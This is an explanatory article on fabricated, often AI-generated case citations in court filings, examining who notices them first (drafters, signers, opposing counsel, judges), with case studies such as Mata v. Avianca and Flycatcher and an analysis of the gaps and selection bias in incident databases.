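# Who detects fabricated case citations in court filings, and how late

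## How does an invented case reach a court, and who has a chance to notice?

Since 2023, courts have found citations of invented decisions in filings by lawyers and litigants. These citations usually come from generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which people use for legal research and drafting, and which can make up a decision's name, date and reference. The scholar Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of these incidents, had recorded 1,058 cases in the United States by the start of June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). About 60 percent involved people representing themselves, and the rest involved lawyers.

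Invented cases are harder to explain in lawyers' filings. A lawyer is trained, usually has access to a legal database, and often works with a colleague who signs the document. Another lawyer and a judge then read it. Any of them could look the case up, and who does so first depends a good deal on what each usually checks.

### What a citation is and how to look one up

Under the principle of *stare decisis*, American courts must follow earlier decisions on the same legal topic, as Georgetown Law Library explains. A lawyer who argues that a lawsuit was filed too late therefore needs an earlier decision in which a court held that a similar lawsuit was filed too late. The lawyer includes a citation so that readers can find that decision.

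A case citation usually shows where to find a decision in a "reporter", a series of books that collects decisions. Dingledy's *How to Find a Case with the Citation* uses the example *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), a Supreme Court decision from 1954 that begins on page 483 of volume 347 of United States Reports. For other courts, the parentheses also name the court. A lawyer who quotes a passage adds its exact page, called the pinpoint or "pincite". In Salisbury University's labeled example, *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994), the decision starts on page 913 of volume 60 of the Federal Reporter's third series, the pincite is page 915, and the court is the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. Some citations give a database number instead of a book and page, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw.

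To check a citation, a reader types the volume, reporter and page into Westlaw or Lexis, the two main subscription databases, or into CourtListener, a free one run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The decision appears if the database holds it. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents the possible results of CourtListener's automated lookup. The citation 576 U.S. 644 returns *Obergefell v. Hodges*, while 1 U.S. 200 has a valid form but returns "not found". "33 Umbrella 422" fails because no such reporter is on the list, and an ambiguous abbreviation can return several decisions. The reader still has to compare the name of the returned decision with the name in the brief.

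A failed lookup is strong evidence that a citation was invented, but not proof. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of automatic citation checking, found 132 genuine citations in its test set that returned nothing on CourtListener, even though CourtListener holds about 18 million citations. A careful reader who finds nothing there then checks a second database and, if necessary, consults the docket (the dated official list of everything in a case) or the clerk of the court that supposedly decided the case.

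Language models can produce convincing citations to cases that don't exist because they generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Citations have a rigid form and are common in the training text, so a model can supply a plausible case name, volume number, court and year without consulting a reporter. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination". Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Around 25 percent were false in the early GPT-3.5 models. The rate fell to 1.23 percent in a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but was 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures are minimums, because the study counted only citations that led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The newer models also cited more cases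 per document, and more obscure ones, so lawyers are less able to spot false citations from their memory of famous cases than they were in 2023.

### Five kinds of false citation

A fabricated citation refers to a decision that does not exist, or credits a real decision with words or a holding (the legal point the court decided) that it does not contain. Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five kinds, which they drew from court filings. All the examples below come from their paper, and all but the wrong page number come from real litigation.

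| Kind | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A self-represented plaintiff in *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Search for the name and reference in a full database; no such case turns up |
| Name and reference that do not match | A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the number and compare the names |
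| Wrong page | A brief cites page 511 of a decision for a passage on page 514 | Open the decision at that page, in a version that shows the reporter's page numbers |
| Misquotation | The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two* quoted words about courts' power "to police themselves" that do not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the opinion for the exact words |
| Misstated holding | A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, a point the opinion does not address | Read the opinion |

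In a blog post on the same research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out that a database lookup can identify a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but someone has to open the opinion to find a wrong page, a misquotation or a misstated holding. A paralegal can run the lookups without knowing any law, but deciding whether an opinion supports a sentence in a brief takes someone who understands both.

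Typing mistakes can look like fabricated citations. When the Princeton team ran their software on appellate briefs written before language models arrived, they found more than ten such mistakes. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659, when the volume should have been 276. Looking up the mistyped number fails or leads to the wrong place, much as it would for an invented case, but searching by name finds the real *Vela*. A wrong page number is even weaker evidence of fabrication and does not establish it by itself.

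### The people a motion passes

The drafter has the first chance to notice an invented case. In traditional research, the lawyer finds a case by reading it in a database, so somebody has seen the decision before the citation goes into the draft. Someone later does a cite-check, looking up each authority again to confirm that it exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point. When a chatbot writes the passage, the citation enters the draft before anyone has opened the case, so the cite-check is the first time anyone looks it up. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers who skipped the cite-check have told courts that they lacked the time.

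The lawyer who signs the filing, often a supervisor, has the next chance to notice, but normally reads for argument and style and trusts the drafter on the authorities. In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, requires at least one attorney of record to sign every motion. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. The certification also covers "later advocating" the paper, so it still applies after filing. If a lawyer violates the rule, the court may impose a sanction, and the law firm shares responsibility unless there are exceptional circumstances.

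Rule 11 does not tell the signer to open each cited case. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, questions whether the rule deters invented citations and calls for an amendment. Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida, also wants the rule amended. Her *Rules Suggestion*, emailed to the federal rules committee in May, asked for a certification that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". The Law Reporters, in *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*, expected the committee to consider the proposal in October 2026. She modeled it on *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, decided the day before her email, in which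 the Florida Supreme Court added nearly identical words to the state's signature rule, effective June 15, 2026. The new wording mostly spells out a step that the federal rule already implies. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law" and that signing without any inquiry violates Rule 11 as it stands.

Lawyers from elsewhere often need local counsel, a lawyer licensed to practice before the court who joins the case and may file the brief. Local counsel usually focuses on the court's rules and deadlines, and may receive the brief already finished. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which the court discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only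 two of them. The third, who was local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors.

After filing, the motion goes to opposing counsel, the lawyers for the other side. They have a direct reason to look up the cases, because they must read each one to show that it is distinguishable, outdated or wrong. They may still skip a case that supports an uncontested point. An opponent who finds an invented case can raise it in a reply or seek sanctions, but Rule 11 requires them to serve the sanctions motion on the filer and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the sanctions motion never reaches the court.

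Judges, and the law clerks who research and draft for them, look up the authorities a ruling will depend on. A clerk who can decide the motion on other grounds has less reason to look up the rest. When filers do not verify their citations, the work shifts to opponents, clerks and judges, and Liu and colleagues cite several decisions in which courts say these readers are badly placed to do it. The volume alone is a problem. The longest appellate brief in their collection had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

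If the losing side appeals, the appeals court receives new briefs with their own citations, along with the lower court's decision and the authorities it relied on. Appellate judges and their clerks look up the cases relevant to the appeal, and some of the fabrications they find are subtler than an invented case name. In *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit dealt with a fake quotation from a real case, according to UNC Law Library.

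Outside readers have the last chance to notice a fabricated case. They include reporters, law librarians, other lawyers browsing a docket, and the publishers who add decisions to Westlaw and Lexis. Nobody expects most of them to check citations. The publishers do process each citation to turn it into a link, but they work mainly on what judges write. By then, a fabrication in a brief has already been caught or missed.

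### *Mata v. Avianca*, March to June 2023

In the best-known American case, a filing got past most of these people in under four months. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air carriage. His lawyers wanted legal authority for their argument that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

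Steven Schwartz did the research. According to Castel's sanctions order, Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years, and his firm worked mainly in New York's state courts. The firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its cheaper service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT instead, believing it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and its response contained no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that did not exist. In a declaration quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Schwartz swore that the citations "appeared to be genuine" and that the excerpts included captions, analysis and internal citations.

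At some point Schwartz looked for the full text of the main authority, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), and could not find it. Castel could not determine whether this happened before the filing or only before a later affidavit. If it happened before the filing, the drafter had the key evidence that the case was fake before anyone else did, and cited it anyway.

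Schwartz was not eligible to appear in that federal district, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca testified that he had read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He had opened none of the cases and relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Looking up the cases would have raised questions at once, although at least one citation led to a real decision. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another invented case, was cited as 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, where *United States v. ISS Marine Services* begins. Someone who checked only that the citation led to a decision would not have noticed the mismatch.

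Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law" in the filing, and listed seven decisions they could not find. That makes opposing counsel the detector, the first person or body to doubt the citations on the record. The detection lag, the time from the filing to that first recorded doubt, was 14 days. Familiarity with the field probably helped. According to Above the Law (2023), Bart Banino, one of Avianca's lawyers, said that his firm specialized in aviation law, could tell the cases were not real, and even suspected a chatbot.

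The warning had no effect on the other side. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz, by his own account, still assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere. Castel also searched for the cases and couldn't find several of them. Because the reply was already on file, we can't know whether the court would have checked without it. On April 11 and 12, six weeks after the filing, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

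On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, that attached what purported to be all but one of the cited cases. Six were excerpts of opinions ChatGPT had invented, and reading them would have exposed them as fake. *Petersen* cites itself as precedent. *Varghese* begins as a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese and becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking. The docket number given for *Varghese* belongs to an unrelated immigration case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the court had never issued the *Varghese* decision.

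Castel issued an order to show cause on May 4, requiring LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. The first admission that the cases were bogus came on May 25, 85 days after the filing and 71 days after Avianca's lawyers had questioned them. Castel held a hearing on June 8, and on June 22 he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Because the court had begun the sanctions process itself, he had to find subjective bad faith, which is harder to establish than carelessness. He found it in what the lawyers did after the warnings and in LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry before signing. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth soon after the March reply or the April orders.

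The wider public noticed after the admission. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, described lawyers on Twitter poring over the docket and quoted one post from May 26. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an appendix. According to a law librarian writing for UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both included its full text at first and added links to the citations inside it, some of which were also fake. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image. By June 2026 one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a case about disciplining a lawyer for invented citations.

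## What does the record show about who notices first, and what does it leave out?

In *Mata*, Castel's order shows who first doubted the citations, and on what day. The records of most other cases give much less detail. Researchers and legal publishers have gathered more than two thousand court decisions about false material from AI, mainly to show how common the problem is and how judges respond. Nobody appears to have published a count of who noticed first, but Charlotin's case summaries allow a rough one. Among 56 of his entries on American lawyers, the opponent noticed first in four, the court in three and the filing lawyer in one. The other 48 do not identify who noticed first.

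### The main collections

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, runs the largest collection of these cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of how AI models behave when the right legal authority is missing, counts 2,203 court matters in the collection by late October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*, a law firm's review from mid-2025, found only 129 cases in the collection. Some of the growth may reflect better collecting, since contributors such as Jesse Schaefer and Robert Freund now supply many of the entries.

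Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he calls a judgment call. He lists *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, in which the trucking company alleged in reply that Warfield's filings relied on nonexistent cases. The judge noted the allegation, imposed no sanction and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction over the company. Charlotin also lists *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, in which the court never established whether a self-represented plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. He ran the brief through his own checking software, PelAIkan, which flagged at least two.

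Each entry in the database represents a decision that discusses the problem, and that decision may impose no penalty. Vaquill AI's *hallucination tracker charlotin risk manager*, a legal data company's analysis of the database's download file, found 587 US entries involving lawyers on October 12, 2026. Only 116 of them were flagged for a professional sanction. Many of the others record a warning or an order to show cause.

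For each decision, the database gives the court, the date of the decision, the type of party, the AI tool if known, the kind of false material, the outcome and any penalty. Some entries add a written summary. The database has no column for who noticed the false citation or when the filing that contained it was made. So *Mata* appears only under June 22, 2023, the day of the sanctions, more than three months after Avianca's lawyers had questioned the citations.

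*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the University of New South Wales's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession in Sydney, draws on a separate collection of 520 cases from ten countries between January 2023 and September 2025. The United States accounts for 319 of them, Australia for 87, Canada for 57 and the United Kingdom for 31. The Centre's rule is broader than Charlotin's in that it accepts any proceeding whose official court record mentions suspected or confirmed use of generative AI in a party's material, whether or not the material was false. It excludes incidents known only from the press.

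The Centre also tried to work out when the parties had used AI in each case, but it did not publish the results because the record of proceedings often does not show the date. Of its five detailed summaries of Australian cases about lawyers, only the one of *Valu v Minister for Immigration* identifies who spotted the problem, which was the minister's side. In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration*, the lawyer sent the court amended submissions "when challenged", but the summary does not identify who challenged him.

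Legal publishers provide a third kind of record. Westlaw and Lexis put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses or cites a suspected AI fabrication. The warnings are meant to stop readers from relying on the citations, but librarians can also search for the wording to find the labeled decisions. On June 5, 2026, UNC Law Library found 889 labeled decisions on Lexis, 673 of them federal, and 797 on Westlaw, 645 of them federal. Both totals were lower than Charlotin's US count at the time. Westlaw's notice refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", and neither publisher says in its notice who found them.

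These label counts are also hard to repeat. Westlaw changed its wording in the spring of 2026, and the librarian found out only because an automatic search alert had stopped working. Lexis was replacing its notice as the librarian wrote, and the new text was not yet searchable.

The Sydney collection and the publishers' labels were compiled separately. Most of the other published counts start from Charlotin's list, including MBHB's, Vaquill AI's and part of the set of filings that Liu and colleagues compiled at Princeton. When these counts agree, it is mostly because they share his data, and they all inherit his rule that a case is included only if a court has written something.

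### How many of the filers were lawyers

Self-represented litigants outnumber lawyers in every one of these counts, though the gap was tiny in mid-2025.

| Count | Cases covered | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBHB, mid-2025 | 129 worldwide | 62 | 59 |
| UNSW, to September 2025 | 520 in ten countries | 351 | 139 |
| Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | US cases in Charlotin's database | 160 | 114 |
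| Vaquill AI, October 2026 | 1,492 in the US | 885 | 587 |

The third row comes from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a review by Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher. The rows don't show a trend, because they cover different places and categorize people slightly differently. The self-represented share in the United States, however, has been fairly steady at around 60 percent since October 2025. That is far higher than in ordinary litigation. MBHB cites court statistics showing that self-represented litigants appeared in 27 percent of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019.

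The number of lawyers has still risen steeply. Vaquill AI counted 4 US lawyer entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October 12. The total more than doubled in eight months, from 239 on February 18, 2026, when the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit cited the database in an order that eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) quotes.

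Lawyers may be undercounted, at least in Australia, where they account for only 10 of the Centre's 87 cases. Judges there who refer a lawyer to the regulator often remove the lawyer's name from the decision, and some referrals do not appear in any published decision.

Any count of who detects fabricated citations also needs to separate filings by lawyers from filings by self-represented litigants, because the two groups face different opponents. Many of the self-represented people in the database are suing a bank, a retailer or a public body, whose lawyers can look up every case. In *Grimmer v. Citibank* and *Dukuray v. Experian*, for example, the company's lawyers pointed out the invented cases in their reply. A count that combined the two groups would mostly reflect cases where a company's lawyers read a layperson's brief.

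### The nearest things to a count of detectors

Several people have read large batches of these decisions without counting who noticed the fabrications. Pfefferkorn came close. She read the court orders in 114 US cases involving lawyers or paralegals, and opened the dockets when the orders lacked details she needed. She writes that the inaccuracies were found by "either opposing counsel and/or the court's own investigation", but her totals cover other matters, such as which side filed the brief. The plaintiff filed it in 64 cases and the defendant in 35, and the remaining 15 fit neither label.

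In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases to see how lawyers behaved after the errors came to light. Serious consequences were much less common for those who admitted the problem promptly. His published summary notes that opposing counsel "may already have found the problem" by then, but gives no figure for how often this happened.

The Thomson Reuters Institute, which belongs to Westlaw's owner, searched Westlaw for decisions from June 30 to August 1, 2025. *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings* (Warren, 2025) reports 22 cases in which "courts or opposing parties" found citations to nonexistent decisions, but it does not count the two groups separately. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* says that opposing counsel "often" point out the fakes and judges "sometimes" discover them. This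 is a reporter's impression, given without numbers, though it may well be right.

### A tally of 56 entries

Charlotin's written summaries sometimes include who noticed the fabricated citations, so they can be coded for that. The tally below covers every US entry for a lawyer, paralegal or prosecutor in four stretches of the database, as the entries stood between January and May 2026. The earliest stretch includes 14 of the 18 US lawyer entries that Vaquill AI counted for 2023 and 2024. The other three cover a few weeks each, and the four are not a random sample.

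An entry counts for the opponent, the court, the filer (anyone on the side that submitted the document) or someone else only if the text shows them noticing, flagging, identifying or challenging the false material and does not show anyone doing so earlier. An order to show cause does not count as the court noticing, because a judge may issue one after an opponent complains. All other entries are coded "not stated". The coding uses only Charlotin's text, except for *Mata*, where his summary mentions a challenge "by opposing counsel and the court" and Castel's order shows that Avianca's lawyers were first.

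| Date of decision | Entries | Opponent | Court | Filer | Someone else | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to October 2024 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| April 14 to May 22, 2025 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| November 4 to 14, 2025 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| January 9 to 23, 2026 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 56 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 48 |

The four opponents were those in *Mata*, *Warfield*, *Garner v. Kadince* and *Versant Funding v. Teras Breakbulk Ocean Navigation Enterprises*. Charlotin writes that in *Garner*, a Utah appeal, the other side showed that *Royer v. Nelson* existed only in ChatGPT's output. In *Versant*, the plaintiff challenged a supposedly controlling Delaware decision, and the defendants' lawyers at first withdrew it without explanation.

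The three cases credited to courts are *Smith v. Farwell*, *Lacey v. State Farm* and *David v. George Chiala Farms*. According to Charlotin, the Massachusetts judge in *Farwell* thought that some citations "seemed amiss" and then could not find three of the cases. In *Lacey*, a special master, someone the court appoints to handle part of a case, detected the fabricated citations. According to the summary of *David*, the court identified the nonexistent cases, which is weaker evidence that nobody else had spotted them.

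The only filer counted as the first to notice is Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who realized before a hearing that ChatGPT had given him what he called "garbage" cases in text messages. He didn't tell the court, and the judge raised the inaccuracies at the hearing. Crabill is counted because the messages later became part of the disciplinary record. If filers counted only when they told the court about their doubts, this case would go to the judge, and opponents and courts would have four cases each.

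Other borderline entries could also change the order. In at least four summaries, a court tests a citation, but it is unclear whether anyone had complained first. In *Park v. Kim*, when asked to produce a case, the lawyer admitted that it did not exist. The Texas court in *Ex parte Lee* remarked on telltale errors in a brief, the New York court in *Matter of Samuel* "independently verified the error", and the Hawaii court in *Keaau Development Partnership v. Lawrence* found that no Hawaii case called *Greenspan v. Greenspan* existed. Courts would lead opponents by seven to four if the court was first in all four cases, and opponents would lead by eight to three if the opponent was.

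The missing information affects the result far more than any of these choices. In 48 entries, or 86 percent of the batch, the text does not identify who detected the fabrication. Opponents could therefore have noticed first in anywhere from 7 percent of the batch, if they did so in none of those cases, to 93 percent, if they did so in all of them. Information is scarcest in the newest entries, and most of those from January 2026 contain only a category and an outcome. The longer summaries from spring 2025 have headings for the use of AI, the false material, the sanction and the judge's reasoning, but none for how the fabrication was discovered.

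The database also contains errors. Pfefferkorn removed three of her original 117 cases, two because the filer was self-represented and one because it was a duplicate. Conversely, Charlotin tags the Michael Cohen matter, from March 2024, as self-represented, although a lawyer filed the brief with three cases that Cohen had obtained from Google's chatbot Bard. According to the summary, another of Cohen's lawyers made the discovery, so correcting the tag would add a second case to the filer's column in this tally. According to a note in the database, Google's Gemini 2.5 model wrote the summary of one Israeli case, which is another reason to read the orders before relying on the summaries' wording.

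### What never reaches the record

Reading every order in full would fill in many of the blanks, but it would not add cases where no court wrote an order or where nobody outside the court can find it. The Centre lists several ways its search can miss a case.

The Centre calls its 520 cases "the tip of the iceberg". A judge who manages a case closely may catch a fabricated citation early and have it corrected, so the final decision never mentions it. Court staff, judges or opponents may also raise it with the filer, and the parties resolve it before the hearing. If the use of AI makes no difference to the result, the judge may leave it out of the decision. Some courts do not publish the decision, or publish it without the passage about AI and deal with the lawyer separately. In October 2025, the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced that it had referred a practitioner to the regulator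 for citing fake cases, but the case had not appeared in the official reports when the Centre finished its study. Other fabrications go unnoticed, and estimating how many requires reading the briefs themselves.

Access to documents also differs between countries. American federal courts put filings online through a paid system called PACER, so a researcher can find a false citation in a brief even if the judge never wrote about it. Australian filings are often not public, and many Australian courts publish only selected decisions. The Centre gives this difference in access as one reason why the American total is so high.

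American cases can also go unrecorded. If a lawyer withdraws the brief within Rule 11's 21-day window, there may be no order. A settlement can also end a case before the judge rules. In *Truong v. Flint Hills Resources*, the lawyer dropped all the remaining claims after a show-cause order, so the court never decided whether to impose a sanction. *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* ended in a joint dismissal and *Rasmussen v. Rasmussen* in a settlement. All three are in the database because a judge had already issued an order, and they might not have been listed if they had ended a few weeks earlier.

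### Why the tally is not a rate

Whether a fabrication leads to a written order depends partly on who notices it, which creates a selection effect in the record. Suppose that opponents and judges each notice 100 fabrications. Opponents settle most of theirs by letter or email, and only 30 lead to a written order, while judges issue written orders in 90 of theirs. A researcher who codes all 120 cases correctly will still conclude that judges catch three times as many, even though each group caught 100.

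In general, the recorded ratio of opponents to judges equals the true ratio multiplied by the opponents' chance of producing an order and divided by the judges' chance. In the example, the true ratio is 1, so the recorded ratio is 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. Calculating the true ratio from the record requires knowing how the two chances compare, and nobody has measured that.

This bias could greatly change the tally of four opponents and three courts. If a judge's discovery is three times as likely as an opponent's to end in an order, as in the example, the true ratio is 12 to 3, and opponents catch four times as many fabrications as courts do. If the bias is equally strong in the other direction, the true ratio is 4 to 9, and opponents catch fewer than half as many. Both calculations assume that the summaries mention opponents as reliably as they mention courts, which is doubtful when most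 of them mention neither.

The record could undercount detections by opponents or by courts. A judge who finds an invented case can write about it without anyone's help, while an opponent needs the judge to take an interest and may prefer a quick withdrawal to a fight over sanctions. Both would make opponents look less important than they are. On the other hand, an opponent who asks for legal fees forces the judge to rule on the request, and a law clerk who can't find a case may leave it out of the draft and rely on the real ones. The quiet corrections on the Centre's list include some by judges and court staff as well as some by opponents. I think the record probably misses more detections by opponents than by courts, because opponents can easily resolve the matter privately, but the collections contain no evidence that would settle the question.

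A better count would have to start from filings instead of decisions. A researcher could draw briefs at random from federal dockets, look up every citation, and read the later docket entries to see whether anyone objected and what happened next. That would catch an opponent's complaint that the judge ignored or a brief that the filer withdrew, though not a private email between lawyers. It would also be slow and expensive, since most briefs would contain no fabrication. The existing collections include only fabrications that a judge decided to write about. The librarian at UNC Law Library says "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and the collections also leave out instances that were caught but that no court reported.

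## When does opposing counsel catch the fabrication, and when do they miss it?

Some court orders describe day by day how opposing counsel caught a fabricated citation, and others record what lawyers told a judge after missing one. The orders can't show how often opponents catch fabrications.

Opposing counsel usually has to read the cases cited in a brief to answer it, and can also benefit from reporting a fabrication. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a federal case in California, the plaintiff's lawyer told the defendant's lawyer about false citations in the defendant's motion for summary judgment, which asks a court to decide a case without a trial. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that the court let the defendant refile the motion without the invented authorities, but did not let it add new ones.

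But cost discourages lawyers from checking citations, especially on side points that nobody disputes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* points out that Westlaw has a tool that checks a whole brief at once, but a lawyer still has to study each error it reports, rule out typing mistakes and write up the result, and the client pays for that time. Reply briefs are often due within a week or two. A lawyer can also answer an argument without reading the cases it cites, by showing that the rule does not fit the facts or by citing better authority. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citations only if they "seemed off or questionable".

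### A private warning that failed

The most detailed account of a lawyer catching fabricated citations is in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a February 2026 opinion in a trademark case from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. On Friday, June 20, 2025, two of the defendants, Top Experience Company and Affable Avenue, filed separate motions to dismiss the same complaint. By Sunday, Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, had gone through Affable's brief and found at least thirteen decisions that did not exist and eight real decisions that did not contain the quoted words. The brief's "Preliminary Statement" also largely repeated the "Introduction" before it, which added to his suspicion that a chatbot had written the brief.

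That Sunday, MacMull emailed Affable's lawyer a list of the errors. He asked the lawyer to withdraw the brief by 5 p.m. the next day and tell the court why, and warned that Top's lawyers would otherwise have an ethical duty to report it. Affable's lawyer answered on Monday that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription. He promised replacements without giving a date and asked MacMull to "run" a revised draft, which MacMull and the judge both took as a request to check the citations for him. MacMull refused but gave him one more day. On Tuesday, Affable's lawyer wrote that he had already notified the court, but he had not.

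On June 26, MacMull sent the court a letter with the emails attached. Judge Katherine Polk Failla responded the same day with an order to show cause in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2025). She wrote that she was dismayed by the citations and by the lawyer's failure to report them himself.

The detection lag was two days counting to the email, or six counting to the first sign of trouble on the docket. We probably know about the email only because the warning failed. Some private warnings work. In April 2026, Boies Schiller alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to errors in a bankruptcy motion, and Sullivan & Cromwell itself reported them to the court.

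Top and Affable both wanted the court to dismiss the same complaint, so MacMull was not strictly opposing counsel. *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), a New York State Bar Association article, still calls him that, and anyone counting who detects fabrications would have to decide how to classify him. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who did have to answer Affable's brief, had received it only six days before MacMull wrote to the court.

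Affable's lawyer kept filing false material. His July response to the order misquoted *Mata v. Avianca*, and this time Failla caught it by searching for the words on Google, where she found them in an article about *Mata*. On August 8 he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49, but that page is part of a criminal appeal from another part of the country. MacMull reported that one too, within four days. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defense. She chose this severe sanction largely because warnings had not stopped its lawyer, and she allowed MacMull to apply for his fees.

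### Fabrications found while answering a brief

More often, opposing counsel points out the fabrication in its next filing. In *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* (2026), an employment case in Arizona, the plaintiff's lawyers filed two briefs on June 12, 2025, that together cited invented decisions eleven times. The company's lawyers pointed out false citations in their own filings five and eight days later.

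On June 24, the plaintiff's lawyers corrected one of the two briefs. The same day, they filed another brief containing six quotations that do not appear in the real decisions they cited. The company then served a Rule 11 sanctions motion on July 30, received a second set of corrections on August 5, and filed the motion with the court on August 26, after the 21-day window for corrections had closed. It argued that the corrections were incomplete and the explanations implausible. The plaintiff's lawyers blamed a law clerk and a LexisNexis tool, and accused the company's lawyers of a "profound lack of diligence" for failing to find the cases. In March 2026, the court rejected all of this and identified at least 18 false citations or quotations.

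One fabrication in *Montes*, an invented decision cited in a footnote of the complaint, lasted much longer than the others. The complaint was filed on April 18, and the court's order records no objection to the citation before June 17, 60 days later, even though the company had already moved to dismiss parts of the complaint. A motion to dismiss attacks the plaintiff's claims, so lawyers writing one have no particular need to answer a case in a footnote. The company's lawyers caught other invented cases within days when they had to reply to arguments that relied on them.

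Catching fabricated citations early does not necessarily stop the filer from adding more. *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v. LeTennier* (2026) was a mortgage foreclosure appeal in the New York Appellate Division, Third Department. NYSBA reports that the borrower's opening brief cited six decisions that did not exist, and that the bank's lawyers detected them. The borrower's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases in the same response. His reply brief admitted "a serious error" and added still more. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations, 17 of them added after the opening brief. At oral argument he told the judges that 90 percent of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the false citations and $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and fined his client $2,500.

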